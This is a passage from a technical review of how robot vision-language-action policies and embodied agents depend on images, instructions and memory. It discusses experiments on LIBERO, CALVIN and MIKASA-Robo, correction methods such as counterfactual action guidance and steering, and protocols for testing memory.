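| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

Choosing a direction at random would score 50%, with a standard error of five points, so the 63% scored without an image is weak but real evidence that the words had some influence of their own. With an image from the opposite movement, the policy went the wrong way in about two thirds of cases. The average cosine was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so the conflicting image did not simply reverse the movement.

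The robot's state stayed the same while the image changed, so the image could show the arm in one position while the state described another. This mismatch might have confused the policy, but the unpaired image from the same scene can create a similar one, and the policy still moved to the instructed side in 66% of those cases. The further fall to 35% is best explained by the direction the conflicting image suggests.

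Images probably had so much influence here because they predicted the direction of movement in training. For example, a picture of a gripper high above an object usually comes before a downward movement. The policy could learn this association without learning the meaning of "lower". The result shows that ordinary training can produce this dependence, but it comes from one policy with about a billion parameters, trained only on such movements. Other VLAs may not have it.

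### Needing images but missing the object

OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 almost never succeeded with a constant image in *DeRail*. Yet in the LIBERO-Object swaps, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 never closed the gripper on a moved object first, and π0.5 did so in only about a fifth of runs. The two results are compatible if the policies use images mainly for purposes other than finding the named object from a distance, such as recognizing the scene, tracking the arm or adjusting the grip during the last few centimetres.

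A test that varied how far objects were moved supports the idea of local adjustment. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal and left their old places empty, so no other object could attract the gripper there. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the gripper first closed on the requested object. Each policy had 40 runs at each of the two shorter distances and 100 at the longest.

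| Policy | Less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

The π policies corrected for a short displacement much better than for a long one. The paper suggests that the instruction first brings the arm to a familiar area, and the cameras then guide it to whatever is nearby. In π0.5, the action generator's attention to the object also weakens as the gripper gets further away, especially through the wrist camera. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, and each of the shorter distances involved only four scenes, which may have differed in other ways.

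π0.5 often reached the right object but failed to complete the task. When objects were moved by less than 20 cm, its first grasp was always on the right object, but it succeeded in only 47.5% of runs. At 20–30 cm it succeeded slightly more often than it made a correct first grasp (57.5% against 55%), which is possible because a robot can miss at first and recover. An experimenter who moved objects only a few centimetres and recorded the first grasp would conclude that π0.5 finds objects reliably, even though its success rate was 6% when they were moved more than 30 cm.

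## Removing, swapping and switching the instruction

Some tests change the instruction but leave the image the same. When experimenters asked for a different object in this way, OpenVLA-OFT kept fetching the original one, while the π policies changed direction.

Removing the instruction or making it unreadable shows whether the policy needs language to complete the task. Swapping it for a request to do another task possible in the same scene shows whether the robot's actions depend on what the instruction says. Switching to a new instruction partway through a run shows whether language can redirect a movement that has already begun. These results can differ for the same policy, since a robot that obeys a request at the start of a run may ignore the same request once its arm is moving.

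### Masking words in navigation instructions

*Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023) compared the effects of missing and misleading words on three trained Room-to-Room agents. VLN-BERT and AirBert receive up to 30 complete candidate routes and pick the one that best matches the instruction. Recurrent-VLN-BERT chooses its route one step at a time. The table gives the agents' success in new buildings.

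| Instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent-VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns masked | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.6% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| "Left" and "right" exchanged | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |

Without any words, VLN-BERT succeeded in only 30.2% of runs, so it needed the instruction. But it barely used the words "left" and "right". Masking them lowered its success rate by 0.3 points, and swapping them, so that the instruction described the wrong turns, didn't lower it at all. In Recurrent-VLN-BERT, swapping them lowered the success rate by 16 points and masking them by 8, as we would expect of an agent that follows directions.

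Masking nouns harmed all three agents the most. That comparison is uneven, because nouns make up 28% of the words in these instructions, while "left" and "right" make up only 7%. Swapping words avoids this problem because it removes none.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that an agent with the whole route in view can simply match nouns to the objects along it. If only one candidate route passes a piano, the agent can pick it from the word "piano" without using the turns. They tried to correct this by training VLN-BERT on about 6,000 additional instructions with many turns and few objects, but swapping "left" and "right" still lowered its success by only about half a point. The same swap lowered success by 3.2 points in another version, which was trained to fill in missing spatial words and reject routes in the wrong order.

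### Unreadable instructions

A robot arm's need for language also depends on what else identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar ran OpenVLA-OFT for 21,350 episodes in LIBERO and π0.5 for 5,400. They either replaced the letters of the instruction at random or deleted the whole instruction. The table gives the resulting success rates.

| Policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
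| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on one suite | 10–13% | 61–64% | 97–100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 10% | 82–86% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 7–12% | 76–79% | 62–72% |

With an unreadable instruction, the OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on LIBERO-Goal defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. That default is the right task in about a tenth of runs, so the successes on this suite are not evidence that the policies were still using the instruction.

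On LIBERO-Spatial, the OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on that suite tended to succeed on a given task either every time or never. Its average success rate of 61–64% could therefore have been very different with another selection of tasks.

*When Vision Overrides Language* reports similar results with the instruction removed. OpenVLA-OFT still scored 98.2% on LIBERO-Object, 83.2% on LIBERO-Spatial and 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal. In *DeRail*, where the instruction was "remain still", OpenVLA-OFT scored only 58.4% on LIBERO-Spatial. This gap may come from a difference in training rather than from the wording of the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* used the version trained on all four suites, which scored about 20 points higher in Xie and Alanwar's tests than the version trained on LIBERO-Spatial alone. If *DeRail* used the single-suite version, that difference would account for most of the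 gap.

### A different request in the same scene

When Xie and Alanwar replaced the instruction with a readable request for another task, OpenVLA-OFT followed it in LIBERO-Goal but not in LIBERO-Object. In LIBERO-Goal, it completed the requested task in 97% of runs, whether the request kept its original wording or was paraphrased, in 74% when only the content words remained, and in 67% when they deleted 30% of the words. In LIBERO-Object, it completed the requested task in at most 1% of runs and the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%, although the requested object was in view.

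The entropy bound derived earlier would suggest this pattern. In training, the instruction added information in LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene came with ten different instructions, but not in LIBERO-Object, where each arrangement of objects came with only one.

Two separately trained policies could differ for other reasons, so Xie and Alanwar repeated the test with the policy trained on all four suites. With the same weights, it followed 98% of swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal and none in LIBERO-Object. A claim that a policy "ignores language" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scenes.

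π0.5 behaved like OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal, where it completed 97% of swapped requests. In LIBERO-Object it completed the requested task in 28% of runs, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. In many of the runs that ended with neither task, the arm may have gone to the requested object's training location, as in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

However, 28% is high compared with that study, where π0.5 grasped the newly requested object first in two of 200 runs. Xie and Alanwar used a public version of π0.5 from LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. Different weights, scenes or requests may explain the discrepancy.

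Both policies learned from LIBERO demonstrations but behaved differently, so redundancy in the data does not determine the outcome by itself. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the training recipe. They also tried to create redundancy deliberately by fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in a corner of every outside-camera image, using a different colour for each task. With the squares, the image identified the task in every training frame, as it does in LIBERO-Object. They trained a control policy without the squares.

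Redundancy alone did not make the policy trained with squares drop its instruction. It completed 92% of requests that conflicted with the square, against 93% for the control. With unreadable instructions, it carried out the task that the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of runs, so it had not learned what the colours meant.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the policy learned to use the instruction because the base model could already process language, so it fitted the demonstrations without the squares. The colours may also have been harder to learn because the squares were small and the fine-tuning changed the network only in a restricted way. The experiment shows that a policy can keep using a redundant instruction, but not why OpenVLA-OFT stopped using it in LIBERO-Object. Training on LIBERO-Object scenes with several possible requests each would test this more directly.

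### Whether ignoring a redundant instruction is a fault

One could object that OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour in LIBERO-Object is efficient, because reading the instruction adds work without any benefit if the scene always reveals the task. Reading it may even reduce success, since a policy that depends on the words will do worse when they contain errors. With random letters, OpenVLA-OFT kept at least 97% of its success there, whereas π0.5 fell to between 62% and 72%.

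The removal test cannot resolve this objection. A policy that ignores the instruction only when it is redundant will succeed with a blank instruction, and so will a policy that always ignores it in that scene. If a user clearly asks for a different object, the first policy will fetch it, but the second will still fetch the usual one. OpenVLA-OFT fetched the usual object almost every time, so in this scene it had lost the ability to follow a different instruction.

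That may be harmless in a factory cell where only one task ever occurs, but it matters in a kitchen, where a user gives an instruction because several tasks are possible.

If the training data never paired the scene with the new instruction, the robot may have understood the words but lacked the skill to carry them out. Recording what the robot does instead helps distinguish a clumsy attempt at the new task from a smooth completion of the usual one. But a policy might also fall back on the usual task because it cannot do the new one. To test whether the robot ignored the instruction or lacked the skill, an experimenter can remove the usual target and see whether the robot now succeeds, or give an instruction that takes no skill to obey, such as to stop.

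### New requests in LIBERO-CF

*When Vision Overrides Language* removed the usual target in part of its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns 50 new, feasible tasks. Fifteen tasks target objects that were previously background (CF-Spatial), ten target a different object (CF-Object), ten require several steps with new targets (CF-Long), and fifteen involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data (CF-OOD). Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

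Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of runs and the object from the original training task in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%. The gripper may touch both objects in one run, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. Neglect of the instruction also varied. X-VLA, a smaller policy, completed 47.6% of the new CF-Long tasks but none of those in CF-Object.

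The experimenters then removed the original target from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. Success rose from 1.1% to 14.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 34.4% to 51.1% for π0 and from 24.4% to 54.4% for π0.5. Since π0.5 could perform the task once the familiar object was gone, many of its failures did not come from a missing skill. Removing an object also leaves fewer things to grasp, so the arm may sometimes have reached the requested one without following the instruction. Running the same scenes with an empty instruction would show how often that happens.

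The problem also appeared on a physical robot. The experimenters fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one each of picking up the other two. When they asked for the left cup, the robot took the middle one in 8 of 10 trials. In another scene, the well-practised task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for only the apple, the robot often added the banana too.

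### Amplifying the effect of the words

In many failures, the instruction did change the robot's action, but too little. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), the correction proposed in *When Vision Overrides Language*, enlarges this change. At each query it computes an action chunk with the instruction, a_cond, and another without it, a_uncond. The robot then executes

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

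The term in brackets is the shift due to the instruction. With ω = 1 the formula returns the ordinary action, and larger values exaggerate the shift.

Suppose the usual block is on the left and the requested one is on the right. Without the instruction, the policy would move 4 cm left (−4). With it, the policy moves only 1 cm left (−1), so the instruction shifts the movement by +3. Setting ω = 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, or 0.5 cm to the right. If the instruction had made no difference, the shift would be zero and the movement would stay at −4 for any value of ω.

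The simpler version of CAG gets a_uncond by giving the same policy an empty instruction. The other version gets it from a second policy trained only on vision. The table compares the ordinary policies with the two-policy version on LIBERO-CF.

| Policy | Requested task, ordinary | Requested task, CAG | Original task, ordinary | Original task, CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |
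| π0 | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |

For π0.5, CAG raised success at the requested task by 8.5 points and contact with the requested object by 15.5. The version without a second policy raised them by 3.6 and 9.7 points. On the physical robot, success rose by 17.2 points and contact by 9.4 on average. The experimenters used ω = 1.5 for the π policies and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. They chose these values after comparing several, apparently on LIBERO-CF tasks, which may slightly inflate the method's measured gains.

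All three policies abandoned the original task much more often than they completed the new one. OpenVLA-OFT's completions of the original task nearly halved, but its success on the requested task rose by less than two points. A drop in completions of the original task is therefore poor evidence that a robot has begun to follow its instructions. The second policy's result is also harder to interpret, because the difference between two separately trained networks includes more than the effect of the words.

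Additional demonstrations helped too. For four alternative requests on the physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of them, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each and 22 of 40 with two. With CAG, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30 trials. The extra demonstrations broke the link between scene and task, but they also taught the robot the movements, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better use of language.

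Removing the instruction from random training examples, a common way to train one network for both terms of such a formula, had the opposite effect. On CF-Spatial, the resulting policy completed 3.7% of the requested tasks even with guidance, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary π0.5. Training on examples without instructions seems to have taught the policy to act without needing them.

### Changing the instruction during a run

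Policies follow instructions best on the LIBERO-Goal suite, at least when the instruction comes before the first movement. *DeRail* uses this suite to test what happens when the instruction changes later. The robot begins one task, and after a set number of steps the experimenter replaces the instruction with one for a different task. The software discards the remaining actions from the old chunk and clears any stored context. The robot then has 300 steps to complete the new task.

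Each of the 90 ordered pairs of different tasks occurs once at each switching time. The last column of the table gives the results with a correction explained below.

| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | Step 25, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% | 44.4% |
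| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 34.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 65.6% |

π0.5's success rate fell from 90.0% when the instruction was switched at step 10 to 34.4% when it was switched at step 25. At the recordings' rate of 20 steps per second, this 15-step delay is three quarters of a second. The standard error of the lower figure is about five percentage points, so chance cannot explain the decline. Comparisons between policies are less exact because a faster arm will have got further with the old task by the time of the switch.

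In many failures, the arm completed or drifted towards another task, which *DeRail* calls "trajectory hijacking". For example, after the instruction switched from moving a bowl to turning on the stove, an arm already close to the bowl might grasp it anyway. The other task is not necessarily the one the robot had started.

A second benchmark, built in the CALVIN simulator, helps to identify the cause. Its scene contains three coloured blocks and a button. The experimenters place the arm partway towards one of these objects and give the policy an instruction for a different one. π0.5 succeeded in only 23.3% of runs from positions early in the movement, 5.8% from the middle and 0.8% from late positions. The policy received no earlier instruction in these runs, so memory of one cannot explain the failures, and the arm's position and the image must be enough to cause them.

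These results still don't show that the policy ignores the new words, because it may never have learned to reach the blue block from just above the red one. Telling it to stop is a better test, since standing still doesn't require that skill. Yet the policy that *DeRail* fine-tuned on "remain still" often failed to stop during a task, and tended to continue the grasp when its gripper was already close to an object. Its training may have lacked examples of standing still beside an object, but it had learned to stand still and did not need to find a new path.

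*DeRail* also compares the actions that a policy predicts from the same image under four different instructions. In some states the four predicted movements are nearly the same, so the instruction has almost no immediate effect, while in others they point in clearly different directions. A policy's reliance on language can therefore change within a single run.

Attention maps from OpenVLA-OFT are consistent with this. When the experimenters changed the instruction midway through a run but kept the image fixed, attention in the last layer of the language model stayed on the gripper and the old target. A new instruction also shifted attention less at that point than at the start of the run. Showing where the words lose their influence requires interventions inside the network.

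### Steering away from the old movement

Since different instructions often still produce different actions, *DeRail* uses these differences to correct the robot. Counterfactual Action Steering (CAS) works as follows at each query after the switch:

1. For each possible task i, compute dᵢ, the average distance from the gripper to the nearest points on that task's demonstrated paths.
2. Select the tasks other than the requested one for which dᵢ is below a threshold. Their demonstrations pass close to the gripper, so they are the most likely to interfere.
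3. Query the policy with the requested instruction to get a_target, and with the instruction of each selected task h to get a_h.
4. Execute the corrected action:

a_final = a_target + λ Σₕ (1/dₕ)(a_target − a_h)

The constant λ sets the overall strength of the correction, and the correction grows as the gripper gets closer to an interfering path. The command to open or close the gripper remains the one the policy predicted for the requested task.

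CAS is closely related to CAG. With one interfering task and a weight of w = λ/dₕ, the formula becomes

a_final = a_h + (1 + w)(a_target − a_h)

This is the CAG formula with ω = 1 + w, except that the comparison uses the instruction for a competing task instead of no instruction. The simulations limit w to 0.6, so ω is at most 1.6, close to the 1.5 that CAG uses for the π policies.

CAS improved all five policies at every switching time in both benchmarks. On LIBERO-Goal with a switch at step 25, π0.5 gained ten points, only a small part of what it had lost. In CALVIN, CAS raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for the middle positions, but only from 0.8% to 14.2% for the late ones. On a physical robot told to pick up a block of the other colour, π0 succeeded in 22 of 80 trials without CAS and in 52 of 80 with it.

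Larger movements alone do not explain the improvement. Scaling up the ordinary action made performance worse, and so did reversing the correction. CAS still helped when the experimenters kept the corrected action the same size as the original. The policy's response to the new instruction therefore often pointed in a useful direction but was too weak to overcome the pull of the nearby object.

Success also depends on which tasks the correction steers the arm away from. From the middle CALVIN positions, π0 succeeded in 6.7% of runs without a correction and in 45.4% with full CAS. A simpler version that always steered away from the task the arm had begun reached 35.4% and needed no recorded paths. Steering away from every other task equally reached 23.3%, perhaps because it also pushed the arm away from objects that were not interfering. Full CAS needs a list of possible tasks with demonstrations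 of each, which a robot in an ordinary home may not have.

Successful CAS runs can also serve as training data. *DeRail* fine-tuned π0.5 on such runs from the early CALVIN positions and tested it without CAS. Its success rate from those positions rose from 23.3% to 57.1%, compared with 32.5% after training on the same number of successful runs made without CAS. From the middle positions, which neither training set included, the model trained on CAS runs succeeded 23.8% of the time and the other model 8.3%. Standard demonstrations rarely show an arm leaving a nearby object to fetch another, and these gains suggest that part of the failure to redirect comes from that gap in the data.

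## Testing whether memory helps and whether its content matters

Suppose a robot sees a user put an apple in the left of two identical drawers, works on other tasks for an hour and then receives a request for the apple. Both drawers are closed, so neither the image nor the instruction indicates which one holds the apple. The robot can do better than chance only if something it stored an hour ago affects its choice.

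An experimenter could erase a robot's memory, much as they would blank an image or an instruction, to test whether the robot does better with the memory than without it. But if the memory records that an apple is on the left, erasing it doesn't show whether the robot used that fact. To find out, the experimenter has to leave the memory in place and change the fact.

### Kinds of memory

The simplest memory is a few recent camera frames, which the policy receives along with the current ones. Older frames drop out as new ones arrive, so this memory helps the policy keep track of an object that an arm has just covered, but not remember an event from an hour ago.

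A learned memory bank stores vectors that a network computed from past observations. MemoryVLA has one bank for visual detail and another for more abstract content, and it saves space by merging similar entries. People can't read these vectors, so an experimenter can't simply find the one that represents "left drawer" and edit it.

Text records are easier to edit. They are common in agents where a language model chooses skills, such as opening a drawer, and a separate policy moves the arm. The language model can search these records before choosing a skill. Some of these agents also store images or maps and use text to find them.

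Memories also differ in how long they last. Many policies empty their bank after each run, while others carry records over to later runs.

### Why erasing memory is weak evidence

When a policy reads from a memory bank, it combines the retrieved vectors with its representation of the current scene. Blocking the read removes the stored facts, but it also changes the input to every later layer. Either effect could alter the robot's success rate.

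History can also help a policy for the wrong reason. Suppose that in a demonstration of 100 steps the arm waits for 20 steps and then moves for 80. From the second step on, the rule "do what you did last time" correctly predicts whether the arm moves at 98 of 99 steps. A policy that learned this rule would match the recording almost perfectly, but on its own it would never start moving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen et al., 2020) study policies that exploit such correlations instead of the information they need for the next action. Erasing the history of such a policy could change its behaviour completely, even if it had never used a stored fact about the task.

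Extra training can also change a policy in ways unrelated to memory, which complicates comparing a policy trained with memory to one trained without it. Gong (2026), in *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language-Action Policies for Robot Manipulation*, separated these effects using a π0.5 policy whose performance had stopped improving. One copy received 4,000 more training steps with an added memory, and another received the same training without it. The memory stored up to 32 compressed video clips, recorded when the gripper opened or closed, the arm started or stopped, or the wrist began to turn. Gong also tested the copy with memory while its memory was masked.

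The tests used 11 simulated tasks from RoboMemArena, a benchmark of long tasks that often require information about earlier events. Each policy ran ten times on each task.

| Policy | Average share of stages completed | Tasks fully completed, out of 110 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 57.0% | 13 |
| Trained further without memory | 49.9% | 14 |
| Trained further with memory | 50.9% | 14 |
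| Trained further with memory, memory masked | 54.1% | 15 |

Masking the memory didn't reduce either score, so the policy had apparently learned not to use it. In one task, the policy trained with memory succeeded in nine of ten runs, whether or not its memory was masked. The copy trained without memory succeeded in seven, but this small difference apparently didn't come from the first policy using its memory during the runs.

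The counts of completed tasks are a poor test of memory because all the completions came from two of the 11 tasks, and one of those two doesn't require memory. Gong's second experiment provides better evidence. It started from an earlier version of the policy and used only two tasks, both of which require different actions at different times for the same view. In one, the robot had to reopen a drawer it had already used, and never did so in ten runs, with or without its memory. In the other, it had to pour sauce a second time, and succeeded in seven runs with memory and six without.

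Gong argues that the policy could already predict nearly all the recorded actions from the current image and instruction, so training did little to make it use the memory. This explanation fits the results, but Gong did not test it by changing the training objective.

### Which stored information helps

Erasing memory is more informative when a task can't be solved without it. In *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MeMoREval, a benchmark of such tasks. A simulated robot goes through a scripted series of events in an office, studio, home or clinic while its memory system records them. An agent with an empty context must then answer questions or plan actions using only that memory. The agent receives no new images, and the robot carries out the whole plan without revising it, so the agent can't make up for a gap in memory by opening every cabinet.

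Without memory, the agent solved 3 of the 53 tasks. When the experimenters supplied the relevant facts as text, it solved all 53. Its other successes must therefore depend largely on what it had stored. The table shows how the form of memory affected success with the language model Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged over five ways of organizing the memory.

| Stored information | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
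| Text records only | 39% |
| Text and written descriptions of the camera frames | 56–60% |
| Text and the camera frames | 70% |
| Text, frames and a map of objects and their relations | 75% |

Raising the maximum length of the descriptions from 64 to 1,024 tokens improved results only from 56% to 60%. A description has to be written before anyone knows the request, so it may mention several mugs but leave out the colour that matters later, while the frame still shows it.

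The design explains part of the gap, since the basic text records never include colour or texture and ten of the tasks involve recognizing an object by its appearance. The advantage of frames over descriptions also appeared with GPT 5.6 Sol, but not with GLM 5.3 Flash. The comparison therefore measures both what each form of memory preserves and how well a particular model can use it.

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, studied much longer histories in the game Minecraft. Their agent stores five kinds of memory as files: records of past episodes, locations, general facts, reusable procedures and the current plan. It searches short text entries to find an episode and can then open the original image. The next table shows the average number of milestones the agent reached across three game worlds, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when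 the researchers removed one part at a time.

| Memory | Mining a diamond (maximum 10) | Defeating the Ender Dragon (maximum 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| No stored images | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Plain chronological log instead of the index | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| No rewriting of experience into general notes and procedures | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| No persistent memory | 6.3 | 6.3 |

On the dragon task, the complete memory added 9.7 milestones, but the losses from removing each of its three parts separately add up to 20. The parts evidently depend on one another, so we can't treat each loss as that part's share of the benefit. For example, an agent that can't find an old episode gains nothing from the image stored with it.

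Su and colleagues came closer to testing content when they gave new agents the memory of an earlier one that had explored the same world. The new agents had to find iron, gold or diamond. They succeeded in 1 of 12 trials with no inherited memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Agents that received only the part recorded before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than those with no memory, so having a memory to search was not enough. But these partial memories were also shorter, so they may have lacked useful information besides the ore's location. Changing only the recorded location would rule this out.

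### The Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, propose experiments to separate the benefit of memory from the use of a particular fact. Their Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol (IMEP) tests whether memory raises success overall, when it can help, whether changing the memory changes outcomes, and whether those changes depend on the task-relevant fact. It compares a policy's normal behaviour with its behaviour under the following conditions.

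| Condition | What the experimenter does | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked (N) | Prevents the policy from reading memory, or empties it | The overall benefit of memory |
| Oracle (O) | Supplies the correct fact or decision | How well the robot could do with perfect memory |
| Exact repeat (C) | Runs the normal condition again | Random variation between runs |
| Tiny change (U) | Moves each stored number to the next value the computer can represent | Sensitivity to meaningless numerical changes |
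| Same-fact swap (S) | Inserts another record with the same relevant fact | Sensitivity to everything else in the record |
| Different-fact swap (T) | Inserts a record with a different relevant fact | Sensitivity to the fact and everything else |

The experimenter runs each condition on the same tasks with the same random seeds. For pair i, let Yᵢᴬ be 1 if the robot succeeds with its normal memory and 0 if it fails, and let Yᵢˣ be the result under condition X. Over n pairs, the net benefit of the normal memory is

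D_X = (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢᴬ − Yᵢˣ) = (b − c)/n

where b is the number of pairs in which only the robot with normal memory succeeds, and c the number in which only the robot in condition X succeeds. The flip rate is the share of pairs with different outcomes:

ρ_X = (b + c)/n

Suppose that in 200 pairs, memory turns 10 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net benefit is (10 − 10)/200 = 0, so the average success rate doesn't change, but the flip rate is (10 + 10)/200 = 10%.

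Luo and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment where a robot had to remember a colour. The correct colour changed between the robot's first and second attempts, so the records from the first attempt were out of date. The robot succeeded in 23.9% of second attempts when it kept those records and in 23.6% when the experimenters cleared them. Yet the outcomes differed in 134 of the 690 pairs. The robot did better with the records in 68 of these and without them in 66.

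A high flip rate still doesn't show that the policy used a fact. Luo and colleagues therefore subtract the flip rate of the same-fact swap from that of the different-fact swap:

θ = ρ_T − ρ_S

If the different-fact swap flips 30 of 200 outcomes and the same-fact swap flips 28, θ is 15% − 14% = 1 percentage point, and nearly all the sensitivity comes from something other than the fact. If the same-fact swap flips only 4, θ is 15% − 2% = 13 points. The fact explains that difference only if the two replacement records are alike in every other respect.

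Testing whether memory content matters has three requirements. The current observation must not reveal the stored fact, the altered record must reach the policy when it decides, and the fact must still be true. The first requirement also means the robot must commit to one of K options, because if it can try them all, it doesn't need to remember the right one.

Many of the individual experiments had rules fixed in advance, but Luo and colleagues formulated the four questions and their general criteria after they had all the data. The results are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a test of predictions.

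### Finding a cup with the cameras off

In Shell Game, a simulated task from the MIKASA-Robo benchmark, the robot briefly sees which of three cups is correct. The cups then close and look identical, and the robot has to touch the correct one. Luo and colleagues used a publicly available policy with the MemoryVLA design, whose memory banks store information only from the current run.

With the cameras working, the robot succeeded in 94.0% of 200 runs when it could read its memory and in 93.5% when it couldn't. The experimenters then switched the cameras off as soon as the cups had closed. Success was 73.5% with memory and 69.5% without it. Nine pairs succeeded only with memory and one only without it, so

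D_N = (9 − 1)/200 = 4.0 percentage points, and ρ_N = (9 + 1)/200 = 5.0%

If memory made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The upper confidence limit for the benefit was 7.7 points, below the 10-point criterion the experimenters had set in advance.

Surprisingly, the robot still succeeded in 69.5% of runs with neither cameras nor memory, although a single guess would be right only a third of the time. This may be because any touch of the right cup counts as a success, even after the robot has touched a wrong one. The arm may also have started towards the right cup before the cameras went off, in which case its position would still indicate which cup was right. In a separate experiment with working cameras, the arm approached the right cup first in only 88 of 177 successful runs with memory, and in 88 of 178 without it. There is no such count for the runs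 in which the cameras went off.

In a larger blackout experiment, Luo and colleagues also scrambled the retrieved vectors. They either shuffled the numbers within each vector or replaced them with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Each condition had 400 pairs.

| Change to memory | Outcomes flipped | Net loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0% | 0 points |
| Tiny numerical change | 1.00% | 0.50 points |
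| Numbers shuffled | 6.75% | 4.75 points |
| Numbers replaced at random | 7.25% | 4.75 points |
| Reads blocked | 6.25% | 4.25 points |

Scrambling the memory reduced success about as much as blocking it did. The scrambled vectors go through the same calculations as the normal ones, so the benefit of memory here is unlikely to come from extra computation. The arrangement of the stored numbers seems to matter, although the scrambled vectors may also have disrupted the policy because they were unfamiliar.

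This experiment can't identify which fact mattered, because shuffling does not reliably preserve the right cup and random replacement does not substitute a different one. The 0.5-point difference between their flip rates was also too small to distinguish from chance.

### Remembering a colour

Luo and colleagues swapped memory contents between runs of Remember Color, another MIKASA-Robo task. The robot sees a coloured cube, which disappears, and then has to pick out the cube of that colour from three or five candidates. It makes two attempts, and in this experiment its memory carries over from the first to the second. At the start of the second attempt, they replaced the robot's stored memory with that from another run, whose target colour was either the same or different.

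Across 388 pairs, exact repeats flipped no outcomes. The tiny numerical change flipped 11.9% of outcomes, the same-fact swap 13.1% and the different-fact swap 14.2%. Averaged over the versions with three and five cubes, θ was 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4.

The 11.9% is striking because no stored fact had changed. In a closed loop, a tiny difference in the first movement can grow until the gripper misses a cube. Random variation in the simulator can't explain the flips, since exact repeats never changed the outcome. But the numerical change may not be the only cause, because the experimenters wrote the altered records into memory with a procedure that the exact repeats skipped, and that procedure may also have had an effect.

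The other two conditions show that most of the flips in the different-fact swap would probably have occurred without a change of colour. The swap's 14.2% flip rate is therefore not enough on its own to show that the robot remembered the colour. At the upper end of the interval for θ, though, the colour would account for nearly a third of these flips.

These results don't show that the policy can't use stored colours. The robot sees the correct colour again at the start of the second attempt, so a good policy could ignore the old record. This policy also performed close to chance, succeeding 34.0% of the time with three cubes and 23.5% with five, compared with 33.3% and 20.0% for one random guess. If the robot already picks the wrong cube, changing its memory may lead it to pick another wrong cube, which changes its decision but not the recorded outcome.

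New observations also altered some of the replacement records, though these kept most of their swapped content. In 70% to 83% of runs, depending on the condition, the policy read at least one unaltered replacement record at every decision. A cleaner test would put the robot in the same situation after different histories, so that only memory could distinguish the cases.

Luo and colleagues' general criterion for fact specificity would have been hard to meet in any case. It requires the lower confidence limit of θ to exceed the upper confidence limit for the tiny numerical change, which was about 15.5% here. But the same-fact swap already includes the effects of numerical changes and of the replacement procedure, so calculating θ subtracts them once and the criterion in effect subtracts them again.

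### A memory that reduced success

Better prediction on recorded data doesn't guarantee that memory will help when the robot is acting. Luo and colleagues trained the memory components of the MemoryVLA policy further while keeping its main network frozen. Prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training was then 0.123 with the correct memory, 0.148 with a mismatched one and 0.228 with an empty one. By this measure, the policy used its memory and was sensitive to the content.

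When the policy controlled the robot, it succeeded in 10.2% of 500 runs with its memory bank intact and in 18.4% with the bank empty, a loss of 8.2 points from using memory (95% interval 4.0 to 12.6). Memory did harm overall but helped in some runs. In 80 pairs of runs the robot succeeded only with the empty bank, and in 39 it succeeded only with the intact one.

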